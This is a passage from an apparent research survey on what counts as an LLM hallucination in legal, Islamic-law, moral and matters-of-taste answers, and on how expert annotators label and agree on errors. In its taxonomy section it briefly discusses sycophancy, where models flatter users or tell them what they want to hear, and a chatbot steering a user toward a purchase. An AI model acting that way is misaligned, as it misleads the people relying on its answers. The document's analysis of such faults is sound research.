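| Refuted | the decision contradicts the claim | swapping a name, reversing the outcome, changing a condition, or confusing the majority with the dissent |
| Not Found | the decision does neither | adding a precedent that the decision never cites, an argument it never discusses or a detail it never gives |

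The faulty claims all concern real decisions, so a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the errors. For example, a brief might cite a real case but present the dissenting judge's view as the court's holding.

Demir and Canbaz do not mention any annotation by lawyers. They label each claim according to the instruction the model was given when writing it, so a claim meant to be faulty would keep that label even if it happened to be true. This makes the benchmark cheap to extend, but the labels are less certain than they would be if lawyers had reviewed the claims.

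Seven models then received the full text of each decision and labelled the claims. Accuracy ranged from 81 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash had also collected the real notes that served as examples, and if it wrote the claims too, it may have had an advantage. The models accepted 4.3 percent of the refuted claims as supported, but 15.4 percent of those labelled Not Found. They did worst on claims that added a precedent, averaging 72 percent accuracy. Among the refuted claims, confusing the majority with the dissent was the hardest error to detect, at 86 percent.

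Competent lawyers could disagree with some of the labels. One claim describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. The label is Not Found, but the models often chose Supported. Demir and Canbaz agree that the description is legally accurate, but they still call it a hallucination because the models relied on outside knowledge of the statute instead of on the decision.

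A lawyer could reply that the decision names the statute and the statute defines the offence, so the decision supports the description. Another could insist that a checker must use only the cited source, since otherwise any fact a model has learned could count as support. Van Deemter found the same difficulty when he asked how much background knowledge an annotator may use. Using only the cited source suits a test of whether models stick to a text, but it seems too strict for legal writing, because judges cite statutes by number partly to avoid repeating them.

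### Rulings that differ between schools

The four main Sunni schools of Islamic law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) apply different methods to the same texts and can reach different rulings, all of them valid. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that evaluators should judge an answer by the methods of the school in question rather than against a single correct answer. They tested nine models on 718 tasks drawn from seven schools, including three Shia ones. The best model answered 68 percent correctly and hallucinated in 21 percent.

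The hallucinations of concern are invented rulings, misattributed opinions, wrongly cited evidence and made-up legal principles. Each misreports what scholars have said or what texts contain. A user could establish that a ruling was invented without deciding whether it would be a good rule to live by.

The benchmark in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) gives each Sunni school's answer to 120 questions about worship and related duties. One question on which the schools disagree is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent. The Prophet held one for Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists conclude from this that the prayer is prescribed, while Hanafi and Maliki jurists conclude that it is not, because they consider the episode a special privilege of the Prophet.

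Suppose an evaluator has only one reference answer, "It is prescribed", and compares each model's ruling with it. The table contrasts this with two other scoring methods.

| Answer | Only "prescribed" is right | Any recognised ruling is right | The ruling must fit the school named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is prescribed" | right | right | no school to check |
| "It is not prescribed" | wrong | right | no school to check |
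| "Hanafi jurists do not prescribe it" | wrong | right | right |
| "Hanafi jurists prescribe it" | right | right | wrong |

A benchmark that accepts only one ruling as correct would mark the true report about Hanafi jurists wrong and the false one right. Accepting any recognised ruling is fairer to the schools, but the false attribution would still be marked right. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic finance, accepts any legitimate ruling where the schools differ. It found significant disputes in 289 items, or 14.4 percent. The share was higher for questions about zakat, the obligatory alms, at 22 percent, because the schools calculate it differently.

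*IslamicMMLU* (2026) tests reports of a school's position separately from rulings given without naming a school. One set of questions names the school, as in "What is the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer for the five obligatory prayers?" The correct answer is a duty of the community as a whole, and the wrong options include the Maliki and Hanbali positions. Another set of 800 questions asks only "What is the ruling?" to find out which school a model favours. A believer who asks a chatbot the second kind of question will probably take the reply as an instruction. The model can avoid misleading her by naming the school, which turns the ruling into a report that she can check with her own scholars.

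Other researchers remove such questions. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Arabic questions, 1,000 in each of four domains, and had Fanar-1-9B, a small Arabic-centred model, answer them. One expert per domain marked every faulty passage in the answers. The model did worst on Islamic knowledge, where it also made a different kind of error.

| Domain | Answers with a hallucination | Most common fault, as a share of faulty passages |
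|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge | 49.7 percent | wrong evidence or attribution (60.9 percent) |
| Geography | 47.5 percent | wrong fact (59.1 percent) |
| Science | 46.4 percent | wrong fact (92.6 percent) |
| History | 35.3 percent | wrong fact (79.8 percent) |

These rates describe one small model. The religious answers often reach the right conclusion but cite the wrong verse. Such an answer counts as hallucinated under the annotation guide.

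Two research assistants reviewed the experts' labels, and their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). But the experts had already revised or removed every question that they thought had several defensible answers, so this figure is little evidence of agreement on disputed rulings. At least one question on which schools of law differ seems to have remained, a sample question about which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader prostrates. The reference answer is chapter 22, at verses 18 and 77, but Hanafi and Maliki jurists traditionally count only the first. The model's answer, verses 18 and 29, was wrong under either view.

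*The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) describes how a model's answer can omit such disagreements. The Quran commentator al-Tabari listed competing interpretations and recorded who held each one. A model may merge them into a single account. Even if every part of that account comes from al-Tabari, a reader would wrongly conclude that the commentators agreed. Models also invent the chain of named people who passed on a hadith, a report of what the Prophet said or did. Scholars use the chain to judge whether a report is authentic, so an invented chain is a serious error even if the report's wording is genuine.

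El Ganadi's evidence comes from a library project in Palermo, where ChatGPT sorted books on *jihād* mainly by the word's military sense and neglected its sense of inner spiritual struggle. She calls all these faults "AI-induced errors", partly because she thinks "hallucination" makes a fabricated hadith sound like a harmless quirk.

### Advice on what is right

Moral questions have no text that everyone accepts as an authority. The nearest substitute is the judgement of people trained in ethics, which the studies use in different ways.

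Xu, Ji and colleagues tested language models' advice on fertility treatment. They had a model write questions from 168 articles of Chinese law and regulation, and two scholars of medical ethics reviewed the questions. Another model, tuned for the purpose and about 88 percent accurate, scored the 906 open-ended answers. It marked an answer as risky if it misstated facts, contravened the regulations or encouraged something illegal or unsafe. The share of risky answers ranged from 3.8 percent for the large DeepSeek-R1 to 29.9 percent for a small version. Because the standard is Chinese regulation, these rates mostly measure how often the advice was unlawful in China.

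The researchers use the word "hallucination" only for inconsistency. Several models gave inconsistent answers to two questions about the five-woman limit, and one chose two conditions for egg donation that can't both apply under the regulations. The researchers call moral misjudgements "anomalous moral reasoning". In one case, an infertile couple wanted to use sperm from the wife's brother. A leading model approved and encouraged the plan without pointing out that the child's genetic parents would be siblings.

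Their other example of anomalous reasoning is less convincing. In a multiple-choice question about which procedures the rules explicitly prohibit, some models chose the transfer of a monkey embryo into a woman but not the fusion of a horse's egg with human sperm. The researchers object that anyone who prohibits the first should also prohibit the second, because it is more controversial. But the question was about what the rules state, and rules can explicitly prohibit one procedure without mentioning a worse one. The models' answers may well have been wrong, but the only way to tell is to check them against the regulations.

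*MoReBench* (2025) relies less on verdicts. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral cases, such as identifying the relevant considerations and explaining how they interact, and a second expert reviewed each set. Two answers that reach opposite conclusions can therefore both score well. The criteria fall into five dimensions, none of which is hallucination. For *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), 13 models wrote similar criteria for 500 dilemmas. They were told to avoid explicit moral theories and to weight each criterion from −3 to 3. Moral disagreement can still affect the weights. For example, a vegetarian and a butcher could both list the suffering of calves but weight it differently.

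A new project at the University of Passau calls moral faults hallucinations. In the university's announcement, Haimerl (2026) defines "moral hallucinations" as moral fallacies that "deviate significantly from human values". Karoline Reinhardt, the ethicist who leads the project with the computational linguist Annette Hautli-Janisz, says these hallucinations involve distortions in the structure of moral arguments as well as unreliable information. One of the team's example questions is whether keeping a promise is always a duty.

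An output could fit one description but not the other. A model might give a bad argument for keeping a promise that nearly everyone thinks one should keep, or a careful argument for a conclusion that most people reject. A flaw in an argument is easier to demonstrate than a departure from human values, because the evaluator can point to the step that doesn't follow. It is too early to judge the definition, because the project has three years of funding and identifying the key characteristics of moral hallucinations is one of its aims.

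### Two wider taxonomies

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) extends the term "hallucination" to faults that need not involve a false statement. Alongside errors of fact, consistency and citation, its taxonomy includes sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or tells them what they want to hear, and "consensus illusion", in which an answer reflects a narrow range of views but gives the false impression that people broadly agree. It also includes oversimplified answers and answers that get worse when a user writes with poor grammar.

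Sycophancy is harder to fit into a definition than consensus illusion. The taxonomy describes an overly complimentary answer as one that praises something more than is warranted, so someone has to decide how much praise is warranted. Consensus illusion doesn't require that decision, because whether people agree is a question of fact. An account of al-Tabari that merges rival interpretations misleads readers about whether there is agreement.

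*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has a category called "ethical violations", which makes up 6 percent of cases in some analyses. It consists of hallucinations that result in harmful, defamatory or legally incorrect content. In one example, ChatGPT accused a mayor of bribery when he had been the whistleblower. The others are a false accusation against a professor, a chatbot's wrong information about a refund, and invented court decisions. The category groups errors by the damage they do and, despite its name, contains no mistaken moral judgements. All of its examples are false reports, which a factual definition of hallucination already covers.

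Cossio's formal definition, which he takes from earlier work, would also have trouble with moral questions. It assumes a function $f$ that gives the sole correct output $f(s)$ for each input $s$. A model $h$ hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input for which

$$h(s) \neq f(s).$$

The question about the funeral prayer has at least two correct outputs. One could repair the definition by replacing $f(s)$ with a set $F(s)$ of acceptable outputs and counting $h(s) \notin F(s)$ as an error, which is roughly what *SAHM* does. The rulings of the recognised schools determine this set for the prayer, but for a moral question someone has to choose which outputs are acceptable.

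### Whether to widen the term

Supporters of a wider term can point out that flattery and false consensus resemble ordinary hallucinations, since they are fluent and readers may not notice them. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that laypeople sometimes judged GPT-4's ethical advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than a human ethicist's. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, but it suggests that people would be inclined to trust such advice even if it were. However, readers may also fail to notice propaganda or plagiarism, which aren't usually called hallucinations, so the resemblance isn't enough to justify widening the term.

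A better argument for widening the definition of hallucination is that a company that reports only its hallucination rate would then have to count answers that are one-sided without being false. Li, Yi and Chen show that European data protection authorities and developers treat accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination, and accuracy scores miss such answers. They add that people check a model less as it becomes more accurate, which leaves them more exposed to the faults that remain. In one of their examples, a user reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. Every detail about the programme could be true and the answer could still steer the user towards a purchase.

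Most of the faults that a wider definition of hallucination would add already have names, such as sycophancy, bias and anomalous moral reasoning. Separate names are useful because the faults need different remedies. Giving a model a search engine may correct a wrong date, but it won't stop the model from flattering its user. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) discusses hallucination and sycophancy as separate failures, but argues that both labels depend on a reader's normative judgement, since people call an output a hallucination when they don't find it useful. If that were right, there would be little reason to keep values out of the definition. But a reader's values affect only whether she minds an error. Adam Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so a model that gives a spring date is wrong even if the reader has no use for the date.

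A single rate for all these faults would also be hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 answers contain false statements and another 20 contain flattery. Its hallucination rate in the wide sense is 30 percent. If the next version gives 5 false answers and 30 flattering ones, the rate rises to 35 percent, although the model makes half as many factual errors. A lawyer would prefer the new version, but a novelist who wants honest criticism might prefer the old one. Defenders of the wide term can answer that evaluators should publish a rate for each category. That solves the problem, but the shared name then adds little to the separate rates.

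The most serious objection to a wide definition is that it can make one group's values the standard for truth. People disagree on many moral questions, so "human values" is a poor standard for judging answers to them. A team that labels departures from its own values as hallucinations makes a moral dispute look like a technical fault. A developer who trained a model to avoid every answer with that label would teach it one side of the dispute.

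A supporter could reply that evaluators need only name their standard, as Liu and colleagues require. "This advice contravenes Chinese regulations" is fair even to people who dislike the regulations. But an evaluator who says this is only reporting that the advice breaks a rule, without endorsing the rule. That doesn't show that the model was wrong to give the advice, which is what people usually mean when they call advice immoral.

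Consensus illusion is the best candidate to count as hallucination, because it gives a false impression of what people think, and Reiter's rule about misleading readers would already cover it. Including it also partly answers the objection about values, since an evaluator who trained a model to present one contested moral view as settled would produce this error. Sycophancy and bad moral advice are better named and scored separately.

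### The restaurant under the wider definitions

The table assumes that the user supplied no data sheet. If the user did supply one, (b) to (f) are hallucinations under both taxonomies, since each has a category for adding information that the context doesn't contain.

| Sentence | Li, Yi and Chen | Cossio |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Italian food | none | none |
| (b) opened in 1987 | factual contradiction | incorrect fact |
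| (c) amazing atmosphere | sycophancy, if the praise is excessive | none |
| (d) diners should tip | factual contradiction | incorrect fact, and an ethical violation if it costs a diner money |
| (e) wrong to order the veal | consensus illusion, if readers take the view as settled | none |
| (f) everyone agrees it is the best | consensus illusion | incorrect fact |

Under Cossio's taxonomy, sentence (d), about tipping, can be an ethical violation because a visitor who believes it may leave money that nobody expected, much as the airline's customer lost money by trusting a chatbot about refunds. The category doesn't cover sentence (e), about veal, because that sentence states no false fact, even though it is the only moral judgement in the description.

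Li, Yi and Chen's taxonomy does count (e) as a hallucination, but only because (e) hides a disagreement. "Many people think it is wrong to order veal" would not count, and neither would "It is wrong to poison the customers", because people agree about that. The test therefore depends on whether a moral claim is contested, not on whether it is correct, so it would also allow a prejudice that everyone in a society shared.

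## How experts identify and judge errors

Bhagat and colleagues report that 88 percent of stories about India misrepresent something, but that figure depends on who read the stories and what instructions they had. Most such studies follow roughly the same steps. Researchers choose judges, write guidelines, and have the judges mark faulty passages, explain the faults and sometimes grade their severity. The researchers then check the marks and combine several people's labels into one. These steps work best for errors of fact, and each needs some adjustment when no fact settles whether a statement is wrong.

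### Choosing the judges

Studies use very different kinds of expert. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers that language models had written from supplied documents. They hired people with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects to check them, because the task was mostly careful reading. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) studied computer-written basketball reports and needed people who knew the sport. They tested applicants on a report whose mistakes they had already identified. *TALES* recruited native residents of the regions where its stories were set.

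Expertise in detecting hallucinations doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, look for unsupported statements in summaries. In a pilot run, they couldn't judge many of the sports passages because they didn't know European sports terminology, so the researchers removed those passages.

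An entrance test like the one for basketball works because the researchers know the right answers. A similar test on restaurant customs in Seoul would pick good judges for sentence (d), about tipping. For (c), which praises the atmosphere, a test with an answer key would pick people who share the researchers' taste, so it makes more sense to ask whether a candidate has eaten at the restaurant or at others like it. For (e), about the veal, researchers could test whether a candidate can follow a moral argument, but rejecting everyone whose verdict they consider wrong would decide the result in advance. The make-up of the panel will largely determine the result for (e), so the panel should include both vegetarians and people who eat veal, and the study should report the number of each.

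Judges also have to pay attention. Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 native English speakers with good records on a crowdsourcing site, ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check was a line about views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24 percent of the workers passed, and just over half of the 60 error marks the researchers later reviewed were false alarms. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to long texts that may require subjective judgement. Even a study of taste needs factual checks like the one about the Hudson, because a worker who leaves "The atmosphere is amazing" unmarked may be inattentive or may simply like the place.

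### Writing the guidelines

Thomson and colleagues asked judges to compare a text with the real world rather than with the data that the program received. A program given only the fact that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home may infer that the game took place in Memphis. This counts as an error only in the rare cases when the game took place elsewhere. The rule also saves work for people who know basketball, since they don't have to check whether something they know to be true is in the data.

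Even with about four pages of instructions, the basketball judges disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage." Some people use "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, and whether the sentence was true depended on the meaning used. The researchers added a glossary, but it didn't always help, because judges who think they know a word have no reason to look it up.

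In their instructions to annotators, Schmidtová and colleagues give the example of a text that calls an attraction 10 km away "close". They list this under "misleading" errors, as a subjective judgement that can change the meaning of the original text. But they phrase the example as a question, so each annotator has to decide how far away an attraction can be and still count as close.

A guideline could settle both cases by counting the centre and both forwards as the frontcourt and by setting a maximum distance for "close". It could also count an atmosphere as amazing only if online reviewers give it at least 4.5 stars. Judges would then agree almost perfectly about (c), but their agreement would only show that they could read a rating. Little is lost when a rule picks one of two established meanings for a word like "frontcourt", but a rule for a word of taste like "amazing" replaces the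 judges' opinions with a measure that the researchers chose.

*RAGTruth* resembles the running example because about a third of its tasks ask for an overview of a restaurant or nightlife venue. The models received fields such as parking, wifi and ambience, along with up to three customer reviews. The guidelines divide unsupported additions into evident and subtle ones. Subtle additions are inferred details or sentiments, and may include "subjective assumptions or commonly observed norms". If the data sheet covers only food and prices, both (c) and (d) seem to be subtle additions, although a diner from Seoul might object only to (d).

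Niu and colleagues also have a separate label for additions that may be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. Users of the data can then decide whether to count these additions as errors. The label is harder to apply to praise, because the judge first has to decide whether praise can be true.

### Marking passages and giving reasons

Judges usually mark the exact words that are wrong, which helps developers find the fault. But judges can mark the same error in different ways. In one of Thomson and colleagues' examples, a report says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds, but those were another player's figures. A judge can mark the name as one error or the numbers as two. The instructions ask for the marking with the fewest errors, but in a more garbled sentence, two judges disagreed about which player the writer meant and so corrected different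 words.

Judges can also flag the same sentence for different reasons. In (f), "Everyone agrees that it is the best restaurant in town", one judge may find a factual error in "everyone" because she knows diners who disagree, while another may dispute "best" as a matter of taste because he prefers the place next door. A study that records only whether each judge flagged the sentence would show perfect agreement.

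Asking judges to write down their reasons prevents such mistakes. Bao and colleagues asked their judges to add a note to each marked passage and, where possible, to link it to the relevant part of the source. Thomson and colleagues asked for a correction, or for a comment if no correction was possible. Trying to correct an error helps show what kind of error it is. Anyone can replace "1987" with "1994" in (b) and check the result, but replacing "amazing" with "dreary" in (c) only adds a second opinion that is as hard to check as the first. For (c), asking what the judge noticed, such as loud music or harsh lighting, is more useful because other people can confirm those details even if they don't mind them.

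### Grading severity

Reiter objects to treating hallucination as yes-or-no, partly because some errors do much more damage than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, but the same error about the patient's wife will probably make no difference. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them are serious.

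*FaithBench* grades summaries with four labels. A "consistent" summary contains nothing unsupported. A "benign" one clearly adds something, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports the addition and a reader would accept or welcome it. A summary is "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it contains a hallucination. The remaining clear hallucinations are "unwanted". Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49 percent of its summaries and ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted additions counted, but its rate was 84 percent and it tied for seventh when questionable and benign additions counted too. The choice of labels to count therefore affects how models compare with each other. The models date from 2024, and the rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose cases on which automatic detectors disagreed.

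Severity is easier to judge than truth for some subjective statements. Two people who disagree about whether the veal is wrong can still agree that little happens if a diner believes (e) and orders the fish. The "benign" label needs more care because it depends on what a reader would accept, and readers may welcome an unsupported compliment or a prejudice they share.

### Checking the marks

Thomson and colleagues compiled their final list from errors that at least two of three judges had reported, then checked the 796 entries on which the three had not agreed exactly. The three judges and a fourth person saw each reported error without being told who had marked it. All four confirmed 88 percent of the errors, and three of the four confirmed another 7 percent.

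The researchers also asked each person whether others might disagree. All four said no for 697 of the 796 errors, and they never all said yes. This suggests that the original disagreements were mostly oversights or differences in marking. Basketball reports contain subjective words such as "dominated", but these are less common than mentions of points and rebounds.

The question about other people is worth reusing in studies of taste and custom, where researchers otherwise have little way to check a judgment except by collecting another opinion. A second judge who also finds the restaurant dreary doesn't confirm that it is. Researchers can still check the facts in the first judge's reasons, and they can ask the same person again a month later to see whether the verdict was just a passing mood.

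### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. Suppose two experts judge 100 statements.

| | Second expert flags it | Second expert passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First expert passes it | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 statements, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But two people who each flagged 20 statements at random would also agree quite often. They would both flag a statement with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the judges closed. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

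$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its value also depends on how common errors are. If the same two experts had both flagged 40 statements and both passed 40, their raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works for more than two judges and for items that some of them skipped.

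Raw agreement can therefore be high even when kappa is low. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), two language models labelled the psychological needs that lyrics express. For "seeking belonging", their raw agreement was fairly high but kappa was only 0.337, compared with 0.816 for "self-esteem".

The same table gives an error rate of 10 percent if both experts must flag a statement for it to count as an error, and 30 percent if one flag is enough. A developer who wanted a flattering figure could use the first rule and a critic the second, and both would be working from the same labels.

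Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, either. Two people who share a prejudice can agree on every label, giving a kappa of 1. On factual questions, someone can discover the mistake by checking their labels against the facts, but for (c) and (e) there is nothing similar to check against.

### How agreement varies with the matter judged

Judges agree most in studies where they compare short answers with known facts. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 827 Arabic questions on subjects such as health, finance, religion and geography, each answered by 17 models. Two people compared every answer with a verified one. A wrong answer that expressed uncertainty counted as an error but not a hallucination, much as in Kim and colleagues' definition. Even with this extra condition, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98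 for every model.

People agree more about whether an answer contains an error than about what kind of error it is. In the Arabic dataset by Bekhouche and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the broad type and 0.80 on the detailed type.

Agreement is also lower when judges have to decide what a text supports. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition for programs that detect hallucinations. Five people judged each of 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions on whether it contained only information that the reference text supported. They were split on 29 to 32 percent of the items. One disagreement depended on whether "cigarette" means tobacco by default or can cover anything people smoke.

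| Study | What the judges decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScoring 2026 | whether an answer is hallucinated, given a verified answer | kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *RAGTruth* | which parts of a response the documents don't support | the same verdict on 91.8 percent of responses and 78.8 percent of marked passages |
| SHROOM | whether the reference supports everything in a short text | split on 29 to 32 percent of items |
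| *FaithBench* | whether a difficult summary adds anything, and how bad it is | alpha of 0.748 for clear cases, 0.58 with a borderline category |

Annotators for *FaithBench* agreed less when Bao and colleagues included borderline cases. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.748 with only the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, 0.679 when "benign" was grouped with "consistent", and 0.58 when "questionable" was also included as a third category. They attribute the drop to the subjectivity of borderline hallucinations, but some of it may simply come from having more categories to disagree about.

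The table can't be read as a ranking because the study designs differ too much. *RAGTruth* reports raw agreement of 91.8 percent, which would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.83 if each judge flagged about 43 percent of the responses, the share that contain a hallucination in the finished data. The *FaithBench* judges saw unusually hard summaries. They worked alone in the first round, when alpha was as low as 0 in some cases, and discussed their disagreements in the second. The SHROOM judges were members of the public who were fluent in English, and the HalluScoring judges were given the answers.

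None of the four studies asked people whether an opinion was right. The disagreements they found were about what words mean and what a text implies, which arise even when taste and morals aren't involved. People would probably disagree more about whether the veal is wrong than about whether a data sheet mentions it.

### What scientists notice about their own work

Experts can also miss errors in answers about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers at a NASA research centre to write 12 questions each about three of their own papers. A system built on Mixtral, a small and now old model, answered from the text of the papers. The experts first commented freely on the answers as they read them. They then reviewed the answers again using a list of questions about possible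 errors, which the researchers had derived from 68 earlier answers.

| Error | Scientists who reported it unprompted | Scientists who reported it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Getting details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Inventing page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The last column apparently counts only new reports, since all ten scientists had already noticed misinterpretations. They were good at spotting mistakes of substance. One had asked what a diffractive optic is and saw at once that the answer explained it by reflection, refraction and other processes but never mentioned diffraction. But only one scientist noticed a faulty citation without help, because it misspelled or altered the scientist's own name. With the list, eight reported faulty citations, although the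 accompanying text names only five of them.

The list always came second, and no group reread the answers without it, so some of the improvement may come from reading the answers twice. Still, citation errors drew twice as many new reports as any other kind of error, perhaps because readers skip citations unless prompted to check them. Extra time alone would probably have led to more new reports of other errors too.

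A list also steers attention towards the errors its writers thought of, as examples did for the model judge in *JuICE*. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' list of 20 kinds of error has no entry for unsupported praise or breaches of custom, and there was little reason to include either for questions about aeroacoustics. A list for restaurant descriptions would need both, and people from Seoul should help write it.

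The same project shows why it matters who writes the categories. Before agreeing on a list, a specialist in language technology and two scientists separately labelled the faults in the 68 answers. Of their 49 labels, both sides used 20, only the specialist used 14, and only the scientists used 15. In one answer about tests of a microphone array, the specialist noticed only missing details, while a scientist noticed that the answer had the tests in the wrong order. The team later dropped "misleading" from the list because many kinds of error can mislead a reader. Reiter's rule, by contrast, defines hallucination as misleading the reader.

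People also confuse qualities that guidelines ask them to judge separately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several chatbots in three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance or with whether the answer had support, and they relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. Relying on fluency is a particular danger when judging statements of taste, because well-written praise may seem better founded than clumsy praise.

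### The expert's judgement as the standard

In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) define a hallucination as an unhedged statement that a suitably qualified person judges to be incoherent, factually wrong or unverified. They argue that people without expertise in a field can't write good tests for it, because they don't know what matters in that field.

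Their case study uses 64 questions about voting and medicine. A political consultant and a physician supplied the reference answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions. "Who can register to vote in Arizona?" has a single answer, set by law. A question from someone with joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers often doesn't, because a doctor will consider several diagnoses until tests rule some out. The researchers accept this uncertainty as part of the correct answer.

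The researchers then scored all the answers with automatic measures of hallucination. The expert did better than the model on the voting questions, but the physician did considerably worse than the model on the medical questions, even though his answers were the standard. He made many factual claims, speculated about possible diagnoses and cited nothing. When the researchers asked what he would cite, he said "med school". The model, by contrast, referred to recognisable medical knowledge.

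This is a good argument against measures that reward the appearance of evidence, but it also shows a problem with the definition. Norman and colleagues call a statement unverified if it cites no source or an inadequate one. If a model had produced the physician's answers word for word, some of its statements could have counted as hallucinations because they lacked a citation. The definition works better if "unverified" means that the expert can't confirm the statement, whether or not it cites a source.

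One expert per field is also too few to show how far experts disagree. This hardly matters for Arizona's voting rules, but a second physician might have ordered the diagnoses differently. For (e), a vegetarian philosopher and a veal farmer might both seem capable of making the assessment, and the definition would then give two results. To the objection that experts are expensive, Norman and colleagues reply that others can reuse the experts' answers until the law or science changes. Tastes and customs may change sooner, so answers about them would need updating more often.

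### Combining the labels

When several people judge the same text, researchers have to combine their labels. Suppose five residents of Seoul judge the restaurant description. All five flag (b) after looking up the opening year. Four flag (d), three flag (e) and two flag (c). Under a majority vote, (b), (d) and (e) count as errors. If the vote must be unanimous, as *JuICE* required of everyone who checked a passage, only (b) counts. If one flag is enough, all four sentences count.

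Counting only the errors that every judge reports gives a list that few people will dispute, but it misses many errors. In the basketball study, only 61 percent of the verified errors had been reported by all three judges, 90 percent by at least two, and 99.8 percent by at least one. The last figure is almost guaranteed, because an error generally got onto the verified list only if two judges had found it. When only one judge reports a factual error, that judge may be right and the others inattentive, so every report is usually worth checking. Thomson and colleagues found that between 92 and 98 percent of the errors reported by any one judge were genuine.

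Requiring unanimity has another drawback for cultural errors. If only the oldest of the five residents knows that a phrase sounds insulting, the other four will outvote her. For matters of taste, a majority vote is easy to misread. Three votes to two against the veal show that three people on this panel object to it. If the dataset records only "error", a developer may train a model to avoid the statement as if it were a wrong date.

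Keeping the individual labels avoids this. The SHROOM organisers recorded both the majority label and the share of judges who flagged each item. They scored competing programs on how often they matched the majority and on whether their confidence rose and fell with that share, so a good program should be unsure where people are split. In an earlier collection of hotel highlights, about 20 people judged each example, and Schmidtová and colleagues used the percentage who saw a hallucination instead of a single verdict. The best automatic measure correlated at 0.67 with that percentage.

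*Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) says that a consensus label usually summarises judgements rather than giving direct access to the truth. It recommends carrying the uncertainty into the statistics. One way to do this is with a Dawid-Skene model, which uses the pattern of labels to estimate each judge's error rates and the probability of each possible label. A judge who often flags things that nobody else does then counts for less. But the model assumes that every item has one true category, so it treats a person with unusual tastes as error-prone.

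### Estimating what a group knows

Anthropologists use a related method, cultural consensus theory, to study customs. Romney and colleagues introduced it in 1986 to estimate a group's shared answers and, at the same time, how well each informant knows them. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares this to working out the answer key for a test while grading the people who took it.

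In the simplest version, informant $i$ knows the shared answer to a proportion $D_i$ of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, with both answers equally likely. Two informants give the same answer if they both know it, and otherwise half the time by luck. If $m_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which they agree, then

$$m_{ij} = D_i D_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_i D_j), \quad \text{so} \quad D_i D_j = 2m_{ij} - 1.$$

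Suppose Ara, Bora and Chul answer 200 such questions about restaurant manners in Seoul. Ara agrees with Bora and with Chul on 145 questions each, but Bora and Chul agree on only 125. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25, so Ara's competence is 0.9 and the other two have 0.5 each. Counting lucky guesses, Ara is right 95 percent of the time and the other two 75 percent.

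If Ara says that a custom exists and the other two deny it, a majority vote goes against her. Under the model, the chance that she is right is

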